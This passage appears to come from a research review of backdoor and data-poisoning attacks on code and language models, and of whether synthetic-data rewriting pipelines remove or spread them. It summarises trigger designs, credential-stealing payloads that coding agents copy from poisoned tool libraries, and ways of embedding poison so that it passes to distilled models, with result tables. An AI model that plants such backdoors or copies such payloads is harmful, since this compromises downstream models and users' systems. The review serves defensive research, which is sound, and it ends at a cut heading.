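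A clean rewriter would leave the same habits in every example it produces. Suppose an attacker plants 1,000 examples in ChatGPT's style, each with a payload, among 99,000 that people wrote. The style is the trigger, and it predicts the payload perfectly. If a pipeline has ChatGPT rewrite all 100,000, every example will have the trigger but at most 1 percent will have the payload, so the association between them nearly disappears.

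For the same reason, such an attack is at a disadvantage in most synthetic code data. The Code Alpaca seeds already come from a language model, so an LLM's writing style doesn't stand out. The trigger could matter more when a developer has a model rewrite only part of a dataset and leaves the rest as humans wrote it. If flawed code were more common in the rewritten part, the trained model might associate flaws with the rewriter's style, even with no attacker involved. This is a guess, and the effect would require a sizeable difference between the two parts.

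The attack in *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) prompts an LLM to paraphrase text in any style the attacker names, without first training a style-transfer model. It keeps the labels correct and poisons examples that a clean classifier finds hard to assign to the target class, because a model trained on easier examples would learn the class from their content and ignore the style. Correct labels would help such an attack survive a pipeline that writes fresh answers, but the idea has no obvious counterpart for harmful code, where the answer itself has to be bad.

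### A category of task as the trigger

A semantic trigger is harder to remove by rewording, because a faithful paraphrase must keep the subject. The best evidence for code is the clean prompt poisoning attack of Hossen and colleagues. Their trigger was any request about operating-system management, however the user worded it. They defined this category as file system operations, process management, network configuration and automation.

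With 1 percent of the data poisoned, the models produced malicious code for 75 to 86 percent of requests in this category. They did so for only about 1 percent of general Python problems, so they had learned quite well which requests belonged to the category. All 200 test requests had a ROUGE score, which measures overlap in wording, below 0.55 against the training requests, so the models were not just recognising sentences they had seen.

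That result suggests that the trigger would survive a reworded request, but the test was mild. GPT-3.5 wrote both the training and the test requests, and a score of 0.55 still allows a good deal of shared wording. In the same paper, Hossen and colleagues also tested an older attack, Virtual Prompt Injection, whose trigger category was Python problems in general. It reached 70.2 percent on CodeLlama but only 2.1 percent on DeepSeek-Coder and 5.6 percent on StarCoder2. They credit their own attack's better results to its carefully chosen trigger category. The older attack may also have done worse because its test problems came from HumanEval, a hand-written benchmark, and so differed much more from the training requests.

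An evolved task would probably stay in a category as broad as this one. For example, a request to add up the sizes of the files in a folder might gain a constraint that excludes hidden files, a rarer requirement to count only files changed in the last week, or an extra reasoning step that finds duplicates. All of these are still file system operations, and even a task that drifted to monitoring running processes would remain in the category. Rewriting should more often remove a narrow trigger such as file encryption, because a single change of subject can eliminate it.

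A surviving trigger helps the attacker only if the payload survives too. If the payload is in the answer, a pipeline that writes a new answer for each evolved task removes it. Three rounds of evolution on one poisoned seed would then produce three tasks in the trigger category with clean answers. Even if the pipeline kept the original example, three of the four examples from that seed would work against the backdoor. It is unclear how many such clean examples would defeat the attack. The clean data in the original experiment may well have included ordinary file-handling tasks too, and the attack still worked.

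The problem is worse when the rewriter receives the code. Hossen and colleagues used a different payload in each poisoned example, so the models learned a general habit of adding something malicious rather than memorising one fragment. If a rewriter reworded every payload but kept its function, models would still learn much the same habit. But in the main experiments, every payload sat at the end of the answer between the same pair of marker tags. This must have made the habit easier to learn, and a rewriter would probably disturb the pattern. When Hossen and colleagues hid the payloads inside the code instead, the success rate fell from 86.7 to 80.0 percent for CodeLlama, from 75.5 to 66.0 percent for DeepSeek-Coder and from 84.9 to 70.8 percent for StarCoder2.

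When they asked GPT-3.5 to discard examples whose code did not match the request, the attack success rate fell to 4.6 percent or less, even though 5 to 10 percent of the data was poisoned. So even a fairly weak model can notice code that has nothing to do with the task. But GPT-3.5 was told to look for mismatches, and a rewriter usually isn't. A weak encryption mode would be harder to catch this way because it is part of the answer to an encryption task.

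### Code formatting as the trigger

Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, used the layout of a developer's own code as a trigger. Many projects run a formatter, a program that standardizes indentation and line breaks without changing what the code does. Tran and colleagues found that 68 percent of the most popular Python projects on GitHub enforce a style on contributions. Their main trigger was the output of one formatter, Yapf. An attacker does not need to insert the trigger into the prompt, because the developer's editor does it.

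The attacker in this design controls the training and releases a poisoned model rather than a poisoned dataset. Tran and colleagues first trained a code model on about 100,000 real scripts in five styles to make it sensitive to formatting. They then trained it on tens of thousands of completion tasks for one type of flaw, half of them poisoned. Each pair of tasks had a prompt in Yapf's layout, answered with a vulnerable function, and a version of that prompt without the layout, answered with a secure one.

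They did this for five types of flaw and tested the model on scripts that a language model had generated, real scripts on tasks related to the flaw, and a random sample of real scripts. The table gives the percentage of completions from their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, that contained the target flaw.

| Flaw | Generated scripts, Yapf | Generated scripts, unformatted | Related real scripts, Yapf | Related real scripts, unformatted | Random real scripts, Yapf |
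|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation | 94.9 | 3.2 | 90.9 | 5.8 | 46.8 |
| Path traversal | 87.6 | 12.8 | 64.8 | 5.4 | 29.8 |
| Operating-system command injection | 93.0 | 24.4 | 80.9 | 3.6 | 30.8 |
| Cross-site scripting | 94.1 | 17.7 | 95.2 | 9.5 | 83.2 |
| SQL injection | 67.2 | 25.3 | 35.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The attack also worked on Llama 3.3 70B, on a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and on the small CodeQwen1.5, though the distilled model produced SQL injection flaws in only 27.5 percent of triggered cases. The poisoned Qwen models lost 2 to 12 points on HumanEval. The low figures for random real scripts are unsurprising, since a model can hardly write an SQL injection flaw into a function that doesn't involve databases.

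It is less clear whether poisoned data alone could plant this trigger. When Tran and colleagues skipped the first stage and trained only on the paired examples, the rates on related real scripts fell by a few points for most flaws, for example from 90.9 to 87.7 percent for input validation. The preliminary training in styles therefore helps but isn't essential. When they mixed the paired examples with the 100,000 styled scripts in a single stage, the attack failed completely. They blame the dilution of the poison, which would be a problem for an attacker who can contribute only a small part of a dataset. But the failed model's results are almost identical to those of the untrained model, often to the last digit. Training on more than 100,000 scripts would normally shift such figures a little, so the failure may be partly due to the training run itself.

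Tran and colleagues tested defences on the finished model, so we can only infer what a rewriter would do to such a trigger in training data. Layout is about the easiest feature to erase, since a developer could make poisoned and clean examples look alike by running one formatter over the whole training set. A language model that rewrites whole files should have a similar effect if it writes in its own layout. Tran and colleagues found some support for this. They gave the original Qwen model scripts in different styles, each with one function missing, and measured how many edits would bring the new function into line with each style. The number of edits was much the same whatever the style of the prompt, so the model seemed to ignore the formatting around it.

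In that test, the model had to write a function from scratch. A rewriter that copies existing lines may copy their layout too. Of the pipelines described earlier, SwallowCode should erase a formatting trigger most reliably, because its rewriter regenerates every file with style as an explicit goal. OSS-Instruct should usually erase it too, because its rewriter sees only a few lines of the original and writes a new solution. The trigger is most likely to survive in Evol-Instruct when the task itself contains code that the rewriter has to preserve.

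Partly changing the formatting might not disable the trigger. When Tran and colleagues changed some of Yapf's settings and reformatted the test prompts, the attack's success rate for input validation fell only from about 97 to 91 percent with the smallest change, and further as they changed more. Attackers who trained on slightly altered versions of the style lost almost nothing. Because the prompts in the main comparison were unformatted, it is also unclear whether the models had learned Yapf's particular layout or partly just tidy formatting in general. If tidy formatting was the trigger, a rewriter that tidied every file would add it to all of the clean examples, and it would lose its effect in the same way as ChatGPT's style.

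Erasing the trigger leaves the flaw in the code and removes the only feature that separated the vulnerable functions from the secure ones. Because half the data in this experiment was poisoned, the model would see near-identical prompts with contradictory answers, and it might write flawed code about half the time for all users. A developer would notice that more easily than a hidden trigger, but users would be no safer until someone did. If only a small share of the data were poisoned, the flaw would just become slightly more common.

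Formatting is also only one kind of code style. A formatter leaves names, comments and favourite idioms unchanged, but a language model often changes them. Triggers made of inserted lines, such as the code that never runs in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), should be even less likely to survive a rewriter that removes redundant operations.

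### A bias spread over a whole dataset

In the attacks described so far, one can identify the poisoned examples and the feature that makes them harmful. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues built a dataset in which neither can be identified. They told a language model, Gemma 3 or GPT-4.1, to love a certain person, country or religion and to answer the roughly 52,000 Alpaca prompts concisely. They then removed every answer that touched on the target. They used about 100 search patterns per target to catch explicit and implicit references, then had a second model rate each remaining answer three times and discarded the answer if any rating showed favour towards the target. The remaining answers look like ordinary short replies, such as "A software intermediary" as a description of an API.

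Other models fine-tuned on these answers nevertheless acquired the preference. Draganov and colleagues asked each trained model 50 variants of a request to name its favourite thing of some kind and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on answers the same source gave without the instruction to love the target almost never named it. The preference also passed between model families, for example from Gemma to GPT-4.1. In earlier work on *subliminal learning*, a trait also passed through unrelated data, but usually only between models that shared a starting point.

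In the rewording test, GPT-5.1-mini paraphrased every answer in the poisoned set before training, while the prompts stayed the same. The table shows percentages for answers from Gemma 3. The narrow measure counts only the target itself, and the broad measure also accepts three similar names, such as Christianity for Catholicism. The "before" figures come from a control with a random tenth of the data removed.

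| Trained model | Target | Narrow, before | Narrow, paraphrased | Broad, before | Broad, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64 | 44 | 88 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 80 | 60 | 90 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 33 | 8 | 55 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 50 | 44 | 60 | 52 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Catholicism | 66 | 32 | 82 | 52 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Reagan | 78 | 24 | 64 | 34 |
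| GPT-4.1 mini | Stalin | 59 | 22 | 63 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | United Kingdom | 36 | 52 | 52 | 40 |

Paraphrasing weakened the attack more than Draganov and colleagues suggest when they call the reductions marginal. For GPT-4.1 mini, narrow mentions fell by half or more for three of the four targets. Averaged over the targets, they fell from 60 to 33 percent for that model and from 57 to 39 percent for the larger one. No other defence in this comparison reduced them nearly as much. The filters did little because they flagged at most 6 percent of the examples, whereas the paraphraser changed all of them. But the attack clearly survived paraphrasing, since the models still named the United Kingdom as their favourite in 44 or 52 percent of answers, which a clean model almost never does.

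The rise for the United Kingdom, from 36 to 52 percent, may be chance. With 50 questions, a rate near one half has a standard error of about 7 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 10. The Reagan results also suggest noise. The broad measure counts everything the narrow one does, so it should never be lower, but for Reagan it is 14 points lower with GPT-4.1 mini before paraphrasing and 16 points lower with GPT-4.1 afterwards. The drops for the other three targets with GPT-4.1 mini are too large to be explained by chance.

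Draganov and colleagues print paraphrases from the British dataset in which the rewriter changed "Bin liners" to "Trash bags" and "Oh, love, how dreadful" to "Oh, dear, that's awful". At least some answers lost their visible Britishisms, yet the preference for Britain hardly weakened in either model. Unless noise is hiding a real fall, the remaining signal must lie in something less obvious than vocabulary. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn common associations between turns of phrase and subjects during pre-training, but they leave open exactly which features are involved.

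Two of their findings suggest limits. First, the signal depended on the kind of prompt. Training on 5,000 answers to open-ended prompts produced the target in more than half of the test answers, while training on 5,000 answers to moderately open prompts produced it in less than 20 percent. Second, the signal's strength depended on the share of the data that was poisoned rather than the number of poisoned examples. The results in the table come from fully poisoned datasets, so they apply to an attacker who supplies the entire dataset, and a few poisoned seeds in a large pool would not reproduce these conditions.

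They also built a version with a semantic trigger. Gemma 3 inserted the trigger by rewording the Alpaca prompts under a hidden instruction to favour Reagan, and it answered them under a separate instruction to favour Catholicism. After applying the filters for both targets, they trained models on 25,000 of these examples and 25,000 clean ones. The trained models named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan than when it mentioned jazz or robotics, and this conditional preference also survived paraphrasing.

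*Phantom Transfer* tests opinions, not code, and lists coding quality among the objectives it did not test. Code seems less suited to a faint bias in some respects, because a request for a sorting function has fewer good answers than a request for a story. A diffuse signal also seems unlikely to carry a malicious payload, which needs several specific lines. It could more plausibly carry a preference for one software library over another, or perhaps for an insecure default. Inspecting the examples one at a time would not reveal that preference, and any count of flawed code would give a retention rate of zero.

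The survival of such a signal would depend heavily on the type of rewriting. GPT-5.1-mini paraphrased each biased answer and had to keep its meaning. An evolution step followed by a fresh answer would discard the biased answers, so the basic attack should fail unless the pipeline keeps its original seeds. Rewriting files in place is much closer to what GPT-5.1-mini did, so a bias might well survive the change in wording there.

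## Experiments in which a poisoned model answers clean prompts

Most of the experiments so far started with poisoned text and an unpoisoned rewriter. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (NeurIPS 2025), Liang, Ye and colleagues instead poisoned a model, gave it ordinary prompts, and counted how many of its answers contained the poison.

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 4,000 or 5,000 examples, 2 percent of them poisoned (80 or 100 examples). They then had the model answer prompts from other parts of the same public datasets, as a developer would when making training data for a second model. The *infection rate* is the share of these generated examples that contain the poisoned content.

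They tried six attack goals. Three needed no trigger and planted a bad opinion of Donald Trump, the false claim that the mathematical constant e is about 3.14, and the advice that OpenAI is the best technology company. The other three were backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests, answer negatively, or refuse to help. They tried each backdoor with five known types of trigger, largely the same ones that Halloran and Bhatt tried to remove by rewriting.

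The infection rate is a rough measure. Under the study's formal definition, an answer is infected if it contains the planted text as a string, so the rate would leave out a reworded version of the claim but include an answer that repeats the claim and corrects it. Liang and colleagues print one such correction, in which the model gives e as 3.14 and adds that this is actually the value of π. A similar count on code would miss ECB encryption written with a different library and include a function whose comments warn against ECB. It also could not detect a trait that leaves no visible mark, such as the bias in *Phantom Transfer* or the liking for cats that passed through filtered, model-written code in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026).

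### Standard attacks rarely reached the output

Liang and colleagues write that the infection rate for standard attacks stayed below 0.1 percent, but nine of the 21 rates in their tables for these attacks are higher. The highest rate for a backdoor is 0.45 percent. The highest overall is 1.10 percent, for the false claim about e when they planted it as plain text rather than as a question with an answer. The rates in that part of the study are all multiples of 0.02 percent, which suggests that each was calculated from 5,000 answers. If so, the 1.10 percent rate means that a model trained on about 100 poisoned examples produced 55 poisoned answers.

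All 21 rates are below the 2 percent in the original training data, so the poison became rarer in every case. But the reduction was about twofold in the worst case, while the text implies at least twentyfold.

Some of the low rates are also uninformative. The standard attacks that promoted OpenAI succeeded on only 0 and 5 percent of test questions in the poisoned model itself, so it had little to pass on. For the backdoor figures, the table includes no clean model for comparison. Clean models sometimes refuse requests, so a few of the answers counted as infected in the refusal scenario could be ordinary refusals.

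### The mismatch between prompts and poison

Liang and colleagues attribute this to ordinary prompts rarely touching the poisoned topic. They examined about 4.3 million queries from three public datasets and found that 0.09, 0.23, 0.24 and 0.00 percent were related to the poison, depending on the scenario and dataset. A model that praises OpenAI whenever someone asks about technology companies will seldom do so if few prompts are about those companies.

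A small formula makes the argument easier to test. Let q be the share of prompts that touch the poisoned topic, a the share of answers to those prompts that carry the payload, and b the share of answers to all other prompts that carry it. Then

infection rate = q × a + (1 − q) × b

If q is 0.24 percent and the model gives a poisoned answer to every related prompt (a = 100 percent) but to no others (b = 0), the infection rate is 0.24 percent. More poison in the training data can raise a, but not above 100 percent. Liang and colleagues therefore conclude that the rate would never increase, even if the attacker poisoned 40 percent of the data.

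That conclusion holds only while b stays near zero, which is hard to reconcile with their highest infection rate, 1.10 percent. The claim about e concerns the scenario that used a dataset of reasoning problems, and the 0.00 percent figure appears to be for that dataset. Because q is practically zero, the 1.10 percent has to come from unrelated prompts. One possible reason is that a poisoned passage with no question attached teaches the model to repeat the passage's claim anywhere. The rate was only 0.22 percent when the same claim was presented as an answer to a question.

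*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for the mismatch argument by varying the prompts. It started with six backdoored versions of Llama 2 that complied with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. Each served as the teacher for a clean student model, with Alpaca's instructions as prompts. The teachers' attack success rates ranged from 10 to 93 percent, but no student exceeded 6 percent. The trigger words occurred in only about 1 percent of the instructions.

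De Muri and colleagues then built a backdoor whose trigger is a combination of words that are each common in such prompts but rarely occur together. It transferred to student models with success rates of up to about 60 percent. To check the cause, they removed every Alpaca example that contained any of the trigger words, then put the examples back in stages, and the backdoor transferred more strongly as they put more back.

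De Muri and colleagues, however, trained these students to match the teacher's probabilities for every next word, which can lean towards a harmful answer even when the teacher writes a harmless one. A pipeline that keeps only the written answers would lose most of that signal. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) reports that bias passed on more strongly through probabilities than through text. But text was enough to pass on the bias when the prompts matched the poison. After an attacker planted 25 biased examples, 0.25 percent of the teacher's data, the student gave biased answers 76.9 percent of the time on the targeted task, compared with 69.4 percent for the teacher.

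### Code prompts that match the poison

For code, the effect of poisoning depends heavily on how broad the poisoned topic is. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023), the original study of that attack, Yan, Yadav and colleagues used any request for Python code as the trigger and a harmless printed message as the payload. They replaced 1 percent of Alpaca's training examples with poisoned ones and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the resulting data. The message appeared in 39.6 percent of the model's answers to the Python problems in HumanEval and in 3.0 percent of its answers to Java questions.

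Suppose a developer used this model to answer coding prompts, half in Python and half in other languages. With q at 50 percent, a at 39.6 percent and b at 3.0 percent, the infection rate would be about 21 percent, making the poison some twenty times as common in the new dataset as in the old one. The real figure might differ, because HumanEval tests function completion while training prompts are mostly requests for whole programs. Still, mismatch offers little protection when most prompts are about the poisoned topic.

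Production models also write harmful code in response to ordinary requests on certain topics. In November 2024, a user lost about $2,500 in cryptocurrency after running a ChatGPT script that sent a wallet's private key to a fraudulent site. Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025), in *Scam2Prompt*, tested whether this was an isolated case. They had language models write normal-looking programming requests based on the content of known scam pages, then gave the requests to four models released in 2024. About 4.2 percent of the roughly one million resulting programs contained a malicious web address.

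Because the requests came from scam pages, that figure corresponds to *a* in the formula, and the rate over ordinary coding prompts would be much lower. Chen and colleagues also selected 1,377 requests that had drawn malicious code from all four models and tried them on seven models released in 2025. Between 12.9 and 47.3 percent of the requests produced malicious code, depending on the model, though they describe this as a stress test rather than an estimate of everyday risk. Copying does not explain the result. A quarter of the selected requests mentioned a scam address that a model could have copied, but the other requests led to malicious code slightly more often. For DeepSeek's model, the rates were 49 percent without such a mention and 43 percent with one.

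A rewriter may therefore add a malicious payload of its own even if nobody has deliberately poisoned it for a given pipeline, at least for subjects such as cryptocurrency trading. So tests of malicious payloads need clean seeds for comparison, as tests of ECB do.

### Poison embedded in ordinary answers

To get around the mismatch, Liang and colleagues then inserted the poisoned text into otherwise normal answers to unrelated questions, instead of adding separate poisoned examples. This raises b in the formula, because the model learns to produce the text whatever the prompt is about. Infection rates rose to as much as 87.8 percent, for the OpenAI recommendation.

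The table gives results for the three backdoor scenarios in percent. The first number in each cell is the attack success rate on the poisoned model, and the second is the infection rate of its answers to clean prompts.

| Trigger | Harmful compliance, separate | Harmful compliance, embedded | Negative answers, separate | Negative answers, embedded | Refusal, separate | Refusal, embedded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
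| One rare word (BadNet) | 85.9 / 0.05 | 89.9 / 64.5 | 99.5 / 0.15 | 56.6 / 53.0 | 100 / 0.02 | 58.3 / 56.9 |
| Several triggers together (CTBA) | 89.9 / 0.12 | 87.9 / 53.7 | 100 / 0.45 | 18.5 / 61.4 | 99.5 / 0.40 | 27.5 / 64.2 |
| One of several triggers (MTBA) | 85.9 / 0.05 | 92.9 / 22.0 | 95.5 / 0.30 | 64.0 / 58.1 | 96.5 / 0.25 | 42.7 / 26.3 |
| A short phrase (Sleeper) | 84.9 / 0.00 | 90.9 / 62.4 | 24.5 / 0.00 | 50.0 / 65.7 | 54.0 / 0.00 | 47.5 / 61.8 |
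| A phrase naming a topic (VPI) | 85.9 / 0.00 | 85.9 / 66.7 | 98.0 / 0.02 | 52.0 / 63.2 | 98.5 / 0.00 | 53.5 / 61.2 |

Embedding cut the attack's success on the first model from near 100 percent to between 18.5 and 64 percent for four of the five triggers when the goal was negative answers or refusal, though Sleeper's success at producing negative answers rose. It barely reduced success when the goal was harmful compliance. When Liang and colleagues embedded only half of the poisoned examples and left the rest separate, success on the first model recovered to between 69.5 and 100 percent for negative answers and refusal, while infection rates stayed between 35 and 79 percent. An attacker might therefore not have to give up much success on the first model to spread the poison.

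They also trained models in a chain, each on the previous model's answers. The success of standard poisoning fell sharply after the first model, but that of embedded poisoning held steady over five generations. *VIA* (Liang, 2026), a short summary of the work by its first author, concludes that poison in an open model could spread to every model distilled from it. The experiments don't support so broad a claim, because the clean prompts came from the same datasets as the training examples that carried the embedded text. A developer with quite different prompts might see less of that text.

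No payload in the study was code. The planted texts in the scenarios without a trigger were single sentences, and a sentence about Donald Trump can be added to a travel itinerary without breaking anything. A malicious code fragment could in principle be added to any program, as Yan and colleagues did with a printed message, but it would have nothing to do with the task. They found that having ChatGPT rate the training examples and dropping the poor ones removed most of the effect, much as GPT-3.5's check for mismatched code did in the experiments of Hossen and colleagues. A weak cipher mode looks natural in an encryption function but has no place in a program that sorts names, so an attacker could hardly embed it in unrelated answers.

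### When the poisoned seed is the prompt

In a seed-based pipeline with a clean rewriter, each seed goes into the prompt, so a poisoned seed reaches the rewriter without needing a prompt that happens to match its topic. If 200 of 20,000 seeds are poisoned and the pipeline sends each seed to the rewriter once, 200 calls start from a poisoned seed. If a poisoned model instead answered 20,000 general prompts, of which 0.24 percent touched the poison's topic, only 48 calls could bring out the poison. Planting more poisoned seeds increases the first number in proportion, but poisoning the model more heavily does not change the second. The argument that more poison cannot raise the infection rate therefore does not apply to poisoned seeds.

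Evol-Instruct withholds the seed's answer, so a payload in the answer still stays out of all 200 calls, but this protection doesn't come from mismatch. Mismatch gives some protection in Self-Instruct, where the complete seeds in a prompt mostly accompany unrelated tasks. In OSS-Instruct and in-place rewriting, the prompt can contain harmful code that is relevant to the task, and the outcome then depends on whether a clean model copies it.

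Infection rates are also easy to mistake for retention rates, which count only the examples derived from poisoned seeds. If 1 percent of seeds were poisoned and each seed produced one derived example, an infection rate of 0.22 percent would mean that 22 percent of the poisoned seeds had kept their payload. Similarly, the 87.8 percent figure measures how often a model repeats something it has learned to write everywhere, not how often a rewriter would preserve a bad seed.

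The mismatch argument matters again for code pipelines one generation later, when a developer trains a model on poisoned derived examples and then uses it as a rewriter. Hossen and colleagues' models wrote malicious code for about 80 percent of operating-system requests and 1 percent of general Python problems. If 5 percent of the next round's prompts were operating-system requests, such a model would put malicious code into about 5 percent of its answers, five times the share of poison in its own training data. A model that had learned only to misuse ECB would do far less damage, since few coding prompts require encryption.

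## Experiments in which a model writes new code from a malicious example

In a seed-based pipeline, a clean model reads a poisoned example and writes something new. The closest measurements for code come from coding agents, which use a language model to work through a task in steps and run the code it writes. Some agents keep the tools they have written in a library and consult it on later tasks. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted malicious tools in such a library and counted how often an agent wrote the same malicious pattern into a new tool.

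### Copying from a library of stored tools

The library held 232 harmless tools for jobs such as running tests and reading source files, plus eight planted ones. The tasks were 153 real bug reports from Python projects. Wu and colleagues used keywords to select reports involving programming tools from SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark. For each task, a search program chose the five tools whose descriptions best matched the report and put their source code in the prompt. The agent could read these tools but not run them. It then wrote a new reusable tool, ran it and stored it.

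Each planted tool did a useful job but also contained a payload that collected passwords and access keys and sent them to a server. In the experiment, the secrets were fake and the server was on the same machine. Wu and colleagues surrounded the payload with a three-part pattern meant to make an imitating model copy the whole block: a comment presenting the code as compulsory, a wrapper that ran the payload whenever someone used the tool, and a line that ran it when the tool loaded.

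The six models tested have between 22 billion and about 1.6 trillion parameters. The control used the same planted tools with only the pattern and the payload removed. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Tasks yielding a new tool with the pattern | Control | Pattern copied when a planted tool was in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.8 | 13.7 | 53.3 |
| Devstral | 37.3 | 11.8 | 47.5 |
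| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 36.6 | 4.6 | 46.7 |
| Gemma 4 | 23.5 | 2.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-OSS | 20.3 | 0.7 | 25.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3 | 2.0 | 25.9 |

At least one planted tool was in the prompt for 78.4 percent of tasks (120 of 153). This share was the same for every model because the search program worked independently of the model. The last column divides the first by 78.4 percent to give the rate of copying after exposure, which is the study's closest measure to a retention rate. Model size did not predict this rate, since the largest model copied most and the smallest came second.

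One poisoned example can also spread to many new ones. DeepSeek wrote 64 tools with the pattern after Wu and colleagues planted only eight, because the same planted tool could appear in the prompts for many tasks. With a single planted tool in the library, 19.6 percent of tasks still yielded a tool with the pattern, for a total of 30 tools. The control for the same model produced 21 matches, so it is unclear how many of the 30 came from the planted tool.

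DeepSeek copied the pattern in 36 percent of cases when the planted tool's description matched the task least, and in about 70 percent when the match was strong. On the 347 benchmark tasks that the keyword filter had excluded, it copied the pattern in 30.4 percent of exposures. The programming language made almost no difference, as the rate was 39 to 40 percent of tasks whether the tools were in Python, JavaScript or Bash.

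The type of payload also had little effect on how often the models copied it. Wu and colleagues replaced the password theft with five kinds of malware, including ransomware and a program that wipes disks, and each model copied the malware at close to its usual rate. DeepSeek also copied the payload about as often when all it did was send a timestamp. But the malware was only an imitation, and the ransomware changed at most five dummy files. A model might detect real destructive code more often.

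Other agents also reproduce malicious examples. In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) hid malicious code in a tool's documentation examples, and the attack got past the defences in 11.6 to 33.5 percent of cases, depending on the agent and model.

### What the copying rate measures

Wu and colleagues counted a new tool as infected if its code matched the comment, the wrapper or the loading line of the planted pattern, so they counted copied patterns rather than copied payloads. For the full pattern, the two counts were nearly equal, at least for DeepSeek, with 64 matches and 62 payloads that ran and contacted the test server. Ordinary coding habits could not have produced those contacts, so most of DeepSeek's 41.8 percent infection rate must be real copying, even though the control reached 13.7 percent.

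The evidence is weaker for a payload on its own. Wu and colleagues removed the three parts of the pattern one after another, and DeepSeek's rate fell from 41.8 percent to 28.8, 22.2 and then 11.1 percent. They conclude that a model will copy a plain malicious tool without any encouragement. If exposure stayed at 78.4 percent, DeepSeek copied the plain payload in about 14 percent of exposures (11.1 / 78.4). That assumption is reasonable because the search program compares only descriptions, and the payload is in the code.

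The 11.1 percent is lower than the 13.7 percent the same model reached in the control, where there was no payload to copy. The usual matching method also looks for the three parts of the pattern, but Wu and colleagues removed all three in this test. They do not explain what they matched instead, or how many of these payloads ran. If they searched for the payload itself, the 14 percent stands. If they used the usual method, some or all of the 11.1 percent may be ordinary resemblance between tools. They report this test for only one model, the one that copied most in the main experiment.

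The same problem affects the highest rates in the study. Wu and colleagues rewrote the planted tools' descriptions to suit one family of tasks at a time. In the family about pytest, a Python testing program, Qwen copied the pattern in 86.7 percent of tasks, compared with 46.7 percent in its control. The family has only 15 tasks, and DeepSeek matched the pattern in 10 of them under attack and 9 in its control. Python testing code normally uses many wrappers, which may explain some of these matches.

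Across all three families, Qwen's rate rose from 36.6 percent with general descriptions to 63.5 percent with targeted ones. But its control rate on the 85 targeted tasks works out at 35 percent, so its margin over the control shrank slightly, from 32 to 28 points. The controls for the other two models stayed low, and the margin grew from 20 to 34 points for GPT-OSS and from 18 to 39 for MiniMax. Targeting therefore seems to make copying more likely, though by less than the peak of 86.7 percent suggests.

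### Copies of copies

Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the library changed over five rounds. In each round, the agent worked through all 153 tasks, and then newly written tools replaced half of the tools that had not been planted. When the researchers kept the eight planted tools in place, Qwen's rate rose from 34.6 to 66.7 percent and DeepSeek's levelled off at about 53 percent. The other four models' rates stayed close to their single-round values.

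They also removed the planted tools after the first round, so that only the agent's own copies could carry the pattern forward. Qwen's rate still climbed to 68 percent. Gemma's rose by about 5 points, to 29.4 percent, and Devstral's held steady. GPT-OSS's rate fell by half over the five rounds, while DeepSeek's and MiniMax's dropped almost to zero.

Wu and colleagues explain the differences with a formula from the theory of epidemics:

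ρ = c × q × φ

Here c is the chance that the model copies the pattern when an infected tool is in the prompt, q is the number of tasks per round whose prompts include that tool, and φ is the share of newly written tools that get into the next library. Their product, ρ, is the expected number of infected tools that one infected tool produces in the next round. The infection should grow if ρ is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. For Qwen, ρ is 0.442 × 18.25 × 0.910, or about 7.3.

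The table compares this prediction with the observed growth, the average factor by which the share of infected tasks changed each round after the planted tools were gone.

| Model | Copying (c) | Retrieval (q) | Persistence (φ) | Predicted ρ | Observed growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.442 | 18.25 | 0.910 | 7.33 | 1.15 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.317 | 18.50 | 0.758 | 4.44 | 1.04 |
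| Devstral | 0.517 | 16.68 | 0.760 | 6.55 | 0.98 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.200 | 6.54 | 0.993 | 1.30 | 0.87 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.308 | 5.86 | 0.984 | 1.78 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.450 | 12.30 | 0.995 | 5.51 | 0.46 |

The formula predicts growth for all six models, but the infected share of tasks grew for only two. Wu and colleagues say the formula overestimates growth roughly tenfold, though in their own figures the overestimate ranges from 1.5 times for GPT-OSS to 12 times for DeepSeek. Part of the gap is unavoidable because the share cannot exceed 100 percent. If it starts at 35 percent, it can grow by a factor of at most about 1.24 per round over five rounds. The formula could at best describe the early stage of an infection in a large library.

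DeepSeek's collapse instead happened because its infected tools were too specialised to be selected again. Wu and colleagues measured q by adding each infected tool to the original library on its own. In the changing library, infected tools had to compete for the five places with everything else the agent had written, and none of DeepSeek's appeared in a prompt in any of the 765 tasks after the first round. Qwen's infected tools were general-purpose helpers, and they continued to appear in about 65 percent of prompts. So a model that readily copies the poison can still fail to spread it if its copies are not selected again. A data pipeline that sends each seed to the rewriter once per round has q = 1, which leaves much less room for growth.

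Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS copied infected tools they had written themselves 1.34 to 1.44 times as often as the planted originals. This may be a selection effect, since the tools that survive are the ones that are easy to copy. If models that rewrite training data behave the same way, a payload that survives one round of rewriting would be more likely to survive the next.

### An instruction not to copy

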